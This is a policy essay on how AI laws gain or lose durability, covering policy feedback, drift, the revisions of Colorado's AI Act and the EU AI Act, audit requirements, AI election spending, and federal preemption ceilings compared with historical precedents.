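*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) argues that beneficiaries respond to a policy by making investments, which increase what they would pay to keep it. This answers an objection the paper raises, that interest groups' defense of laws that benefit them doesn't by itself explain why passing a law now affects whether it exists later. If AI companies are organized well enough to defend a liability shield, they were presumably organized well enough to win one in the first place, so they would have it today whether or not an earlier legislature had passed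 it.

The model has one firm, two lines of business and two periods. The firm pays a fixed cost each time it switches lines. A government policy makes one of the lines more profitable, but costs the public more than it gives the firm. In the second period, the firm can offer a politician a contribution in return for the policy. The politician cares about both society's total wealth and personal gain.

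Suppose an AI company earns $10 million a period from software that assists doctors. It could instead sell a system that makes diagnoses by itself, which would earn $14 million with a liability shield and $5 million without one. Switching from either product to the other costs $3 million. If the company sells the diagnostic system under the shield, patients bear $10 million in uncompensated harm.

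A company that still sells the assistant software earns $10 million. With the shield, it could spend $3 million to switch to a business that earns $14 million, a net gain of $1 million. A company that has already switched earns $14 million with the shield. Without the shield, it would pay $3 million to return to the old business and be left with $7 million, so the shield is worth $7 million to it. The $6 million difference is twice the switching cost, because the second company has already paid to enter the new business and would have to pay again to leave.

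The politician's calculation changes as well. Before the company switches, the shield lowers society's total wealth by $9 million. Afterwards, the loss is only $3 million, because removing the shield would cause an expensive move. In this example, the politician will sacrifice $3 of public wealth for each $1 of contributions.

| | Company has not yet switched | Company has already switched |
|---|---|---|
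| Value of the shield to the company | $1 million | $7 million |
| Loss to society from having the shield | $9 million | $3 million |
| Contribution the politician requires | $3 million | $1 million |
| Result | No shield | Shield stays |

The two columns have the same company and politician and differ only in the earlier policy. If the shield existed in the first period, the company switched to take advantage of it, and the shield survives. If it did not exist, the company stayed put and would not find a shield worth paying for now. With no switching cost, the company would win the shield whatever the earlier policy was. Under this model, policies should therefore last longer when people have sunk more money into them.

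The result depends on the strong assumption, which Coate and Morris acknowledge, that the firm can lobby and the public cannot. In the example, patients would pay up to $10 million to remove the shield, so they would outbid the company if they were as organized. A law that benefits a few firms is less secure when the groups it harms are also organized, as trial lawyers, insurers or unions sometimes are.

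### Laws that fail to build support

Many laws never gain useful defenders. Galvin and Thurston point out in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that new policies can win over former opponents and attract investment, but not automatically. Some never take hold, and others provoke the opposition that eventually undoes them.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several American reforms meant to benefit the general public at the expense of particular industries. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and removed many special exemptions. It spread its gains across millions of taxpayers, while the industries that had lost exemptions kept their lobbyists, and later Congresses granted many new tax breaks. The 1978 deregulation of airlines also spread its gains thinly, but it lasted. Congress closed the board that had set fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their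 networks around hub airports, new carriers entered, and some old ones failed. Within a few years, the industry that had wanted the old rules had changed form.

A law with thinly spread benefits can therefore survive if it also breaks up the institutions and business plans its opponents relied on, which the 1986 tax law did not do.

Patashnik and Julian Zelizer argued in 2013 that a law's ability to change politics depends on its design, its timing and what its opponents do. Their main recent example is the Affordable Care Act, which has since become the most closely studied case. Republicans worked to discredit the act before most of its benefits arrived. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, use public opinion about the act to show that a new law does not always change politics and that other forces can offset its influence. In states that expanded Medicaid,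 the health program for people on low incomes, governors and hospitals had a reason to defend the money. The act's tax on expensive health plans had no such defenders. Employers and unions knew what it would cost them, while the intended benefit was slower growth in everyone's health spending. Congress passed the tax in 2010 to start in 2018, postponed it first to 2020 and then to 2022, and repealed it in December 2019 before anyone had paid it.

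Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver have described three ways a policy can undermine itself. It can impose losses that organized groups did not expect. Politicians can draw attention to voters' losses, which voters tend to feel more strongly than equal gains. And experience with the policy can produce new alternatives, so that opponents no longer have to choose between the existing law and nothing. European support for biofuels is an example of the first. Farmers, fuel makers and environmental groups all backed the policy at first, but some turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer. The EU then reduced its support without ending it.

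### Drift

A law can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this "drift". The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has lowered its real value every year since. Congress didn't vote to cut it; opponents of a higher minimum wage only had to block an increase.

Hacker's larger example is American social insurance. Most programs survived the conservative governments of the 1980s and 1990s, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced as jobs, families and medical costs changed. Many scholars had concluded from the programs' survival that little had changed. Hacker argues that some of the decline in coverage was deliberate. Opponents who could not repeal a popular program could still stop legislators from adapting it.

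Drift also changes politics. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2019) examines the groups that lose from it. These groups usually cannot get the original law updated, so they look for other places to act, build new organizations and add new policies around the old one. Minimum wage campaigners, for example, turned to states and cities. The paper also covers cases where drift expanded a program, including federal disability insurance.

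An AI law could come to cover less or more over time. California's 2025 frontier safety law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law will cover fewer of the models it was written for. A law that regulates every automated hiring decision would cover more businesses each year as they adopt AI, which would probably increase opposition to it.

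Opponents of a federal AI law can weaken it through drift, by blocking updates as the technology changes. This is easier than repeal because they need only 41 votes in the Senate to stop an update. Sponsors can reduce this risk by letting an agency adjust thresholds and definitions. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change its computing threshold for the most capable models.

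### Two findings that seem to conflict

Freitas-Groff's close-vote study, *How long do policy changes matter*, offers little support for policy feedback. It found no sign that laws build their own support and only slight signs of later momentum or backlash. Measures that directly affected more people also lasted less well, the opposite of what one would expect if beneficiaries usually rallied to protect a law.

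One possible explanation is that feedback scholars have concentrated on large programs such as Social Security, often because those programs lasted. Freitas-Groff's results are averages over all kinds of ballot measures, so a few dozen laws with powerful defenders could have little effect on them. The mechanism in Coate and Morris's model also doesn't require public opinion to change, because a handful of companies can protect a law that voters have forgotten or never liked.

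Fading attention may explain why few laws are ever challenged, while feedback may matter more once a challenge begins, because the outcome depends more on who has organized since the law passed. AI laws are likely to be challenged more often than the average referendum measure, because the technology changes quickly and the companies involved employ full-time lobbyists. Feedback should therefore matter more for AI laws than Freitas-Groff's averages suggest.

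This reconciliation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Feedback is also hard to distinguish from existing political strength. An industry powerful enough to win a law will often be powerful enough to keep it, even if the law added nothing to its influence.

### What this predicts for AI laws

Liability shields and preemption clauses benefit a small number of AI developers most. These developers can design products, choose locations and plan their legal departments around the provisions, and each of these decisions gives them more to lose from repeal. The provisions should therefore be hard to remove once developers have relied on them for a few years.

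Safety and anti-discrimination rules are less likely to gain defenders. A safety rule works by preventing accidents, so nobody can identify the people it saved. An applicant who gets a fair decision from a hiring system has no reason to credit the law. But the companies that bear the costs can calculate them in advance.

A delayed start makes this imbalance worse. Until the rule takes effect, no one has benefited from it and few companies have spent much on complying, so opponents can ask for a postponement without taking anything away from anyone. Companies that expect the postponement will also put off preparing, and can then truthfully say they aren't ready.

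Delay weakens some laws, but it protects a law when the people who will bear the costs are inattentive. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension, starting with people who would turn 62 in 2000, and the change survived. The people affected were in their forties or younger and had no organization dedicated to the issue. AI companies are attentive, so delaying the costs of a law that regulates them would not protect it in the same way.

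### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI law was vulnerable to reversal. It required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in consequential decisions. Businesses had to set up risk-management programs and assess the effects of their systems. Governor Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, but the duties were not due to begin until February 1, 2026, so opponents had more than 20 months to change the law before any company had to comply.

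Technology companies, investors and general business groups used the time to win their first postponement, in the special session of August 2025. In December 2025 President Trump singled out the Colorado act in an executive order against state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the act, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the case. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

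Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 act on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new statute, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so no one in Colorado had protections under it to lose when it was repealed.

Colorado's new law drops the general duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments but keeps several rights for individuals. A bank will have to disclose its use of AI, show a rejected customer the data behind the decision and provide a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Businesses must also explain an adverse decision within 30 days and offer a meaningful human review, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). Individuals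 cannot sue under the law. The state attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

Colorado dropped the provisions that would have made companies look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. The surviving provisions mostly help people after a bad decision, when they can at least see what the law is for. Not everyone regards this as a defeat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its results, which is a fair description of the rights that remain. Colorado's rules are still among the broadest in the country.

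The pressure continued after the replacement passed. In October 2026, while the attorney general's office was still writing the detailed rules, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the obligations to begin at least twelve months after the final rules were published. The office had kept the January date and offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber objected that such a statement would not bind later enforcement decisions, and asked for staged deadlines as a fallback. Staged deadlines would leave some duties unenforced for longer and give businesses more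 chances to contest them.

### The European Union's digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The longest set of rules covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

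In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk stage. The Commission proposed one on November 19 in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. More than 120 civil-society groups and unions opposed the package.

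The Commission wanted to tie the new start dates to the availability of technical standards, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. In May 2026 their negotiators agreed on December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products, delays of 16 and 12 months. The high-risk duties remain in the EU act, whereas Colorado replaced its own.

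Lobbying was one cause, and another was that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance. Even a supporter of the rules could reasonably doubt that hospitals and small software firms would be ready in August 2026.

The act took effect in stages, which allows a rough comparison. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models already applied when the Commission made its proposal, and they stayed largely intact. Negotiators also added a ban on systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. But starting early did not fully protect a rule, since the Commission tried to soften a requirement already in force that companies train their staff to understand AI. The later rules were also broader and more expensive, so they would have been more attractive targets whenever they started.

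Colorado and the EU both revised their laws, which fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. Governments on both continents were worried about competitiveness at the time, and we can't tell from either case what would have happened if the rules had taken effect on schedule. The two cases also don't test the other half of the prediction, that rules favoring a few AI companies will last, because no AI preemption clause or broad liability shield has been in force long enough.

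### When companies defend a rule they once opposed

Companies that have complied with a protective law may come to defend it, especially if complying required a large investment at the start. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury pollution from power plants, over strong objections from parts of the electricity industry. By 2018 power companies had spent more than $18 billion to comply. When the Trump administration reconsidered the legal basis for the limits that year, the industry's main trade groups asked it to leave the limits in place. Dropping them would not get the companies their money back, and some feared that state regulators would then stop letting them recover the cost from customers.

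The same arithmetic applies to an AI rule. Suppose compliance costs a developer $10 million to set up and $1 million a year to maintain. Over five years, repeal before the start date saves $15 million, but repeal just after the setup saves only $5 million. If the setup instead costs $2 million and maintenance $3 million a year, the savings are $17 million and $15 million, so the developer has almost as much reason to fight the rule after it starts as before.

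Many AI duties look more like the second case. Evaluations, reports and audits mostly require staff time, and developers must repeat them for each new model. AI companies may therefore accept safety rules more slowly than the experience with mercury limits suggests.

Auditors are more promising defenders because their revenue continues as long as the requirement does. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, required public companies to have outside auditors check their internal financial controls. Large companies began complying in 2004 and complained about the cost, but most still need these audits. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest public companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, before the requirement had ever applied to them. The accounting profession opposed exemptions and had some success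 in limiting them, though Congress also exempted many newly listed companies in 2012.

Company size explains part of that difference, since audits cost small companies proportionally more. But accounting firms also had fees from large companies to defend and were not yet collecting any from small ones.

Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal requirement. Both could support a new auditing industry with an interest in keeping them. Bullock warns that under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors would then compete to be lenient, because a strict one could lose its customers. Such an industry would defend the audit requirement but might lobby against making the audits harder to pass.

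Bullock prefers the approach in the June federal draft, under which an agency would license auditors, set minimum standards and write rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor could lose its license for being too lenient, which would give the profession some reason to defend strict audits if the agency enforced its standards. But the auditors' support would then depend on an agency that a hostile administration could weaken.

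### Election spending as a measure of organization

Campaign money is a rough guide to who is already organized around AI law. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. By February 2026, Meta had separately committed about $65 million to committees focused on state elections.

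On the safety side, Brad Carson and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart set up a network called Public First with an initial fundraising goal of $50 million. The industry's $190 million was nearly four times that goal. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. These are early figures for money raised or promised, not final spending for the year.

The first primaries had mixed results. In Illinois that March, Leading the Future supported Melissa Bean, who won a Democratic nomination for the House, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost one. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First spent about $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a Democratic challenger. Both sides paid for advertising on subjects other than AI, so these races are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

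The money is better evidence of how few organized interests there are. A handful of companies and investors supplied most of the industry's funds, as expected when a few firms have a lot at stake. The largest known gift on the safety side also came from an AI developer, Anthropic. It already publishes safety frameworks and tests its models, so rules requiring these practices would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that had not started. Its support is like that of the power companies that had already paid for their mercury controls, and it could weaken if a future law required something more expensive.

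## Preemption clauses

Leading the Future and its donors want a single national framework for AI, which in practice means a federal law that overrides state laws. If that law set a ceiling rather than a floor, it would settle federal policy and also prevent all 50 state legislatures from passing stricter rules.

### Why a ceiling is harder to correct

Suppose each legislature independently has a 5% chance each year of tightening its rules on frontier developers. Under a federal floor, Congress and all 50 states can act, so the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 93%. Under a federal ceiling, only Congress can act, so the annual chance is 5%, and the cumulative chance would take about 14 years to reach 50%.

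State legislatures copy one another, so their chances of passing a law are not independent. A law in Wyoming would also matter less than one in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. But a law in one large state is often enough to change what companies do nationwide, because following the same safety procedure everywhere may be cheaper than keeping a separate one for each state.

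A ceiling also removes a source of pressure on Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how the United States came to regulate car exhaust. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers replied that its smog was a special case. A few years later, New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, and the carmakers started asking for national standards. Congress authorized federal rules in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, with an exception that let California apply for waivers. If a federal ceiling had been in place in 1960, California could not have shown that carmakers could meet a limit, and the carmakers would have had no reason to ask Congress for national standards.

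*AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. If Congress overrides state laws now and promises a federal framework later, it loses much of its incentive to write one, because the companies already have what they wanted and legislators who want safety rules have nothing left to trade for them.

In *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), the law professor William Buzbee made the general case for treating floors and ceilings differently, although lawyers often describe them as mirror images. He argues that a ceiling is a "unitary federal choice", because it fixes the minimum and the maximum at once. It prevents state legislatures, state agencies and juries from responding to a danger that federal officials have missed or ignored, as they could under a floor. An industry then has to win only once, in one place, and if the rule goes out of date, no other regulator has the power to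 make up for it.

Businesses object that states also make mistakes, and that under a federal floor those mistakes always make the rules too strict. A company that sells nationally may end up following the rules of the strictest state, even though residents of the other 49 didn't elect its legislators. Congress can correct this kind of mistake, and has sometimes done so quickly. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. Food companies knew what the Vermont law would cost them and had lobbyists in Washington. People harmed by a ceiling that is too low usually don't know how much it harms them and don't have lobbyists there.

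Buzbee's argument is strongest for health and safety rules, where a regulator has to guess how large a risk is. It is weaker when the benefit comes from uniformity itself, as with the format of incident reports.

### How wording sets the scope

How many state laws a ceiling displaces depends largely on the phrase that connects it to its subject. "Relating to" is the broadest phrase in common use. ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to" a benefit plan, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that any law with a "connection with" or "reference to" such a plan qualifies. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 uses similar wording for airline "rates, routes, or services". In 1992 the Court relied on that wording to stop state attorneys general from using ordinary consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements.

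The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 has a narrower preemption clause. It overrides a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" commercial e-mail, and it leaves state bans on deception in place. Bullock calls this a facial test because a judge can mostly decide whether a state law is preempted by reading its text.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law contains. Bullock places it between the other two and expects that courts would judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012).

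That case began after an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing sick cattle. California banned slaughterhouses from butchering animals that could not walk and from selling their meat. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding to the federal requirements for slaughterhouse operations, but California argued that its sales ban did not regulate those operations. All nine justices disagreed, holding that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and that otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by framing it as a ban on meat sales.

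The table shows how the three phrases would apply to imaginary state laws if Congress put each phrase in front of "the development of an AI model".

| State law | "Relating to" | "Specifically regulating" | "Expressly regulates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish the results of safety tests before release | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |
| Nobody may offer children a chatbot that gives advice on self-harm | Probably overridden | Overridden if companies can comply only by retraining the model | Survives |
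| A general ban on false advertising, applied to claims about how a company trained its model | Possibly overridden | Survives | Survives |

The chatbot law is the hard case because its text covers only what companies offer to the public, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* raises the same difficulty, since many existing state laws do not separate development from deployment.

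The draft's supporters and critics disagreed about which laws it would displace. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempted California's law on training data summaries and part of its law on watermarks. A federalized state law is displaced just like a preempted one, but a similar federal duty replaces it. Bullock's longer list included Colorado's replacement AI law, California privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He thought the draft might also displace Idaho's law on chatbots and children.

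Courts would have taken years to settle these questions. In the meantime, developers could have refused to comply with a disputed law, and state legislators would have had to guess which laws they could still pass.

Congress can reduce the guesswork by naming the subjects it wants to preempt. Bullock discusses a 2025 proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, which would have set federal transparency rules and in return displaced state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Bullock thought it struck about the right balance. But the "mental health" category was too broad, because Ball seems to have had AI therapy in mind and the definition would also have covered many harmless laws.

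### How long past ceilings have lasted

Congress can take decades to loosen a federal ceiling. The table lists five well-known ceilings and the time until Congress first returned any power to the states.

| Ceiling | Began | First loosened by Congress | Wait | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette labels and advertising | 1965 | 2009 | 44 years | Exposure of the industry's conduct, support from Philip Morris and a new majority |
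| Employee benefits (ERISA) | 1974 | 1983 | 8 years | Court ruling against a Hawaii law; collapse of some shared insurance plans |
| Airline prices, routes and services | 1978 | Not yet | 48 years so far | – |
| National banks | 2004 | 2010 | 6 years | Financial crisis |
| Commercial e-mail (CAN-SPAM) | 2003 | Not yet | Almost 23 years so far | – |

The median wait is therefore at least about 23 years, although five famous clauses are not a random sample. Congress hasn't fully repealed any of them.

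The two quickest cases also produced only narrow exceptions to ERISA. Federal courts had held that ERISA overrode a 1974 Hawaii law requiring employers to provide health insurance. Congress restored the law in January 1983, but essentially only in its 1974 form, so Hawaii still cannot make it much stronger. No other state has won a comparable exemption. The same 1983 act let states regulate some insurance plans shared by several employers, after a number of these plans had collapsed and left medical bills unpaid. ERISA's main preemption clause is still in force, and large employers have defended it since 1976 through the ERISA Industry Committee. The Supreme Court began reading the clause more narrowly in 1995, 21 years after it became law.

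A federal agency mostly created the ceiling that protected national banks. In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued rules that exempted these banks from most state laws on mortgage lending, including laws against predatory loans. The agency could have withdrawn the rules, but it was Congress that narrowed them, in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, after the housing market had crashed. By then, state attorneys general had been warning about abusive mortgages for years.

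Cigarettes are a closer parallel for AI safety. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packs and forbade states to require a different one. Four years later it voted to bar states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds as well. The Supreme Court was still applying this clause in 2001, when it struck down Massachusetts's limits on cigarette advertisements near schools. By 2009 lawsuits had made the cigarette companies' internal documents public, and the largest company, Philip Morris, supported federal regulation. Congress then let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but they still cannot control its content or require their own warnings on packs.

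Congress loosened the cigarette ceiling in June 2009 and the banking ceiling in July 2010, when Democrats held the White House and their largest Senate majority in three decades. This is what we would expect from the gridlock interval, and it implies that anyone waiting for such an opportunity may wait a long time.

The preemption clauses for airlines and e-mail have stayed in place because no opportunity came to change them. When states tried to limit air ambulance bills, which often ran to tens of thousands of dollars, courts held that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 overrode the limits because air ambulance companies count as airlines. In 2020 Congress protected patients from these surprise bills with a federal rule but did not change the preemption clause. CAN-SPAM, which President Bush signed in December 2003, overrode a stricter California law that the governor had signed that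 September. The California law would have banned most unsolicited commercial e-mail from January 1, 2004.

Congress overrode California's e-mail law in less than three months, and Vermont's labeling law less than a month after it took effect. It has imposed ceilings on state regulation much faster than it has lifted them.

### State ceilings on local smoking rules

States can also set ceilings on what their cities may do, and tobacco companies worked hard to get them. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, explained in 1995 that the industry could win in state capitals but not in every town, so its first priority was always to have states take away local governments' power to regulate tobacco.

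Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 19 states that barred local smoking rules in workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004, and 12 at the end of 2009. Of the states that changed, Illinois had barred local rules for about 16 years and New Jersey for about 21. Delaware had already repealed its bar on local rules in 2002, after eight years. Several states restored cities' power in the same law that made workplaces smoke-free statewide. Nevada's voters restored it through a ballot initiative in 2006, and in South Carolina a 2008 court ruling had the same effect as a repeal.

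Almost two-thirds of the bans in force at the end of 2004 were still in force five years later, even though most of these legislatures had no filibuster and public opinion was moving against smoking throughout the period.

Nineteen states stopped their cities from banning smoking in restaurants, but cities in the other 31 could still do so. Researchers could then check whether the restaurants lost customers, and anti-smoking campaigners could take the results to legislators in states that had not yet acted. A national ceiling would have prevented this, and a federal ceiling on AI audits would prevent any state from running the equivalent test.

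### The federal texts of 2026

Congress had four main proposals on frontier AI before it by the end of November 2026, and they treated state law very differently.

| Text | Effect on state laws | When the preemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Overrides laws "specifically regulating" model development | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July) | Overrides state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No date in its official summary |
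| Senate draft (reported in September) | Overrides state AI laws; scope not public | Not public |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November) | Sets a floor; states may go further | Does not apply |

None of them would simply block state laws, as the failed 2025 moratorium would have done. One reason, Fu and Phillips-Robins note, is that under Supreme Court precedent Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there.

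The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is much narrower than the June draft's. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the three subjects the act covers. States would keep their laws on children, on how businesses and individuals use AI, and on what their own agencies buy. The clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

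However, the summary gives no expiry date. If the act itself has none, the sponsors dropped most of the preemption but made the rest permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

The bill's thresholds could also make the ceiling tighter over time. The act would use the same computing threshold as California's law, and its heaviest duties would fall on developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. According to the summary, a Commerce Department official could raise these thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so the act could lose coverage through drift as smaller companies caught up. Whether a state could then regulate those companies would depend on how courts read "frontier AI" in the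 preemption clause.

The bill would restrict the federal government too. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. That would rule out a repeat of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. It would also leave officials with no alternative if the new power proved too weak.

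Less is known about the Senate draft. Stan, citing Reuters, reported that Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would let the government block the release of some unsafe models and let developers challenge its decisions in federal court. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can judge whether these powers would be worth giving up the state laws.

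The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would set minimum federal rules and let states add stricter ones. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026). Another sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican who wants her state to be able to set its own safeguards, so support for state authority does not follow party lines. But the sponsors have published only an outline, and a floor is easier to promise before they have to find 60 votes in the Senate.

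Democrats gained bargaining power in November by winning majorities in both chambers. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's requirements as the best that had seemed available from a Republican Congress. She is now revising the bill to place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model when its developer fails to control catastrophic risks. These changes would improve what the public gets in exchange for a ceiling. Democrats probably still need to offer some concession, because President Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and his administration has wanted to override state laws since 2025.

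Supporters of preemption can pass it as part of a bill on another subject. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a preemption clause to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. They failed, but they can try again each year.

### Preemption by executive order

After that attempt, President Trump tried to get some of the same effect without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed the executive order that singled out Colorado. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to look for ways to override state rules with their existing powers.

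An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Only the Constitution, a federal statute, a treaty, or an agency rule authorized by Congress can do that. Trump's order therefore worked mainly through threats, which had limited effect. Illinois passed its law on outside audits in 2026, months after he signed the order, and Trahan reports that legislators in many states are asking how far they can go in regulating AI.

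A later president could revoke the order on the first day in office without a vote in Congress, as Trump did with President Biden's main AI order in January 2025. Some of the order's effects would be harder to undo. If the Justice Department persuades a court that a state law is unconstitutional, the ruling stands whoever is president. A rule from one of the two commissions would stay in force until the commission completed the process of withdrawing it. A state that had weakened a law to protect its broadband money would have to pass the stronger version again.

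### The case for one national rule

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A patchwork is a serious problem when obeying one state means disobeying another, or when each state requires different paperwork. So far the frontier laws have not created either problem. For example, a developer that reports a serious safety incident within 72 hours meets the deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. California allows 15 days and the other two allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

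The June draft would have made California's 15-day deadline the national rule, with a 24-hour deadline for incidents that threatened imminent death or serious injury. For other incidents, this ceiling would have given developers more time than two of the three states did. The case for uniformity is stronger when it concerns laws that states might pass later. If 20 states passed audit laws with different standards, developers could spend a great deal on repeated audits without making anyone safer.

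Federal expertise is a stronger argument. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the federal nuclear regulator, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, and the Food and Drug Administration, which employs thousands of scientists. Few states could match either. Bullock thinks the same is true of AI. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard. Bullock also argues that Congress should start before an emergency, because a federal agency needs years to build this expertise.

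National security is also a reason to regulate AI federally. Federal agencies hold the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and state regulators generally cannot see it. The risks of AI also cross state lines, as Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

These are good reasons for a federal law, but most don't justify a ceiling. Congress could build the same agency, hire the same experts and give them the same secret information while leaving states free to go further. Courts already set aside a state law if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, even when the federal statute has no preemption clause. A ceiling helps only by lowering compliance costs where state and federal duties overlap without conflicting.

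The better argument for accepting a ceiling is that companies and many Republicans want one, and Congress may be unable to pass any federal AI law without their support. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed. Bullock thinks preemption can be a fair exchange if it covers only what the federal law itself covers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lists narrow, conditional preemption among the elements of a serious federal framework.

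Bullock fears that a broad ceiling would lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely, and the historical record makes that fear look reasonable. Congress took decades to loosen three of the five ceilings in the table, or still hasn't loosened them, and their subjects changed more slowly than AI does. Federal laws have also drawn on state laws. Parts of the June draft's transparency section came almost word for word from California's SB 53. If states had been unable to pass such laws, Congress would have had less to copy, and in 2028 it may want a stronger state law to copy.

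In *AI Federalism*, Bullock imagines a ban on state regulation of electricity soon after it reached American homes in the 1880s, to show how little anyone can foresee about AI at this stage. The federal government would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines. In fact, cities regulated electricity first, states began taking over in 1907, and Congress put wholesale sales between states under federal regulation in 1935, after courts had ruled that states could not regulate them.

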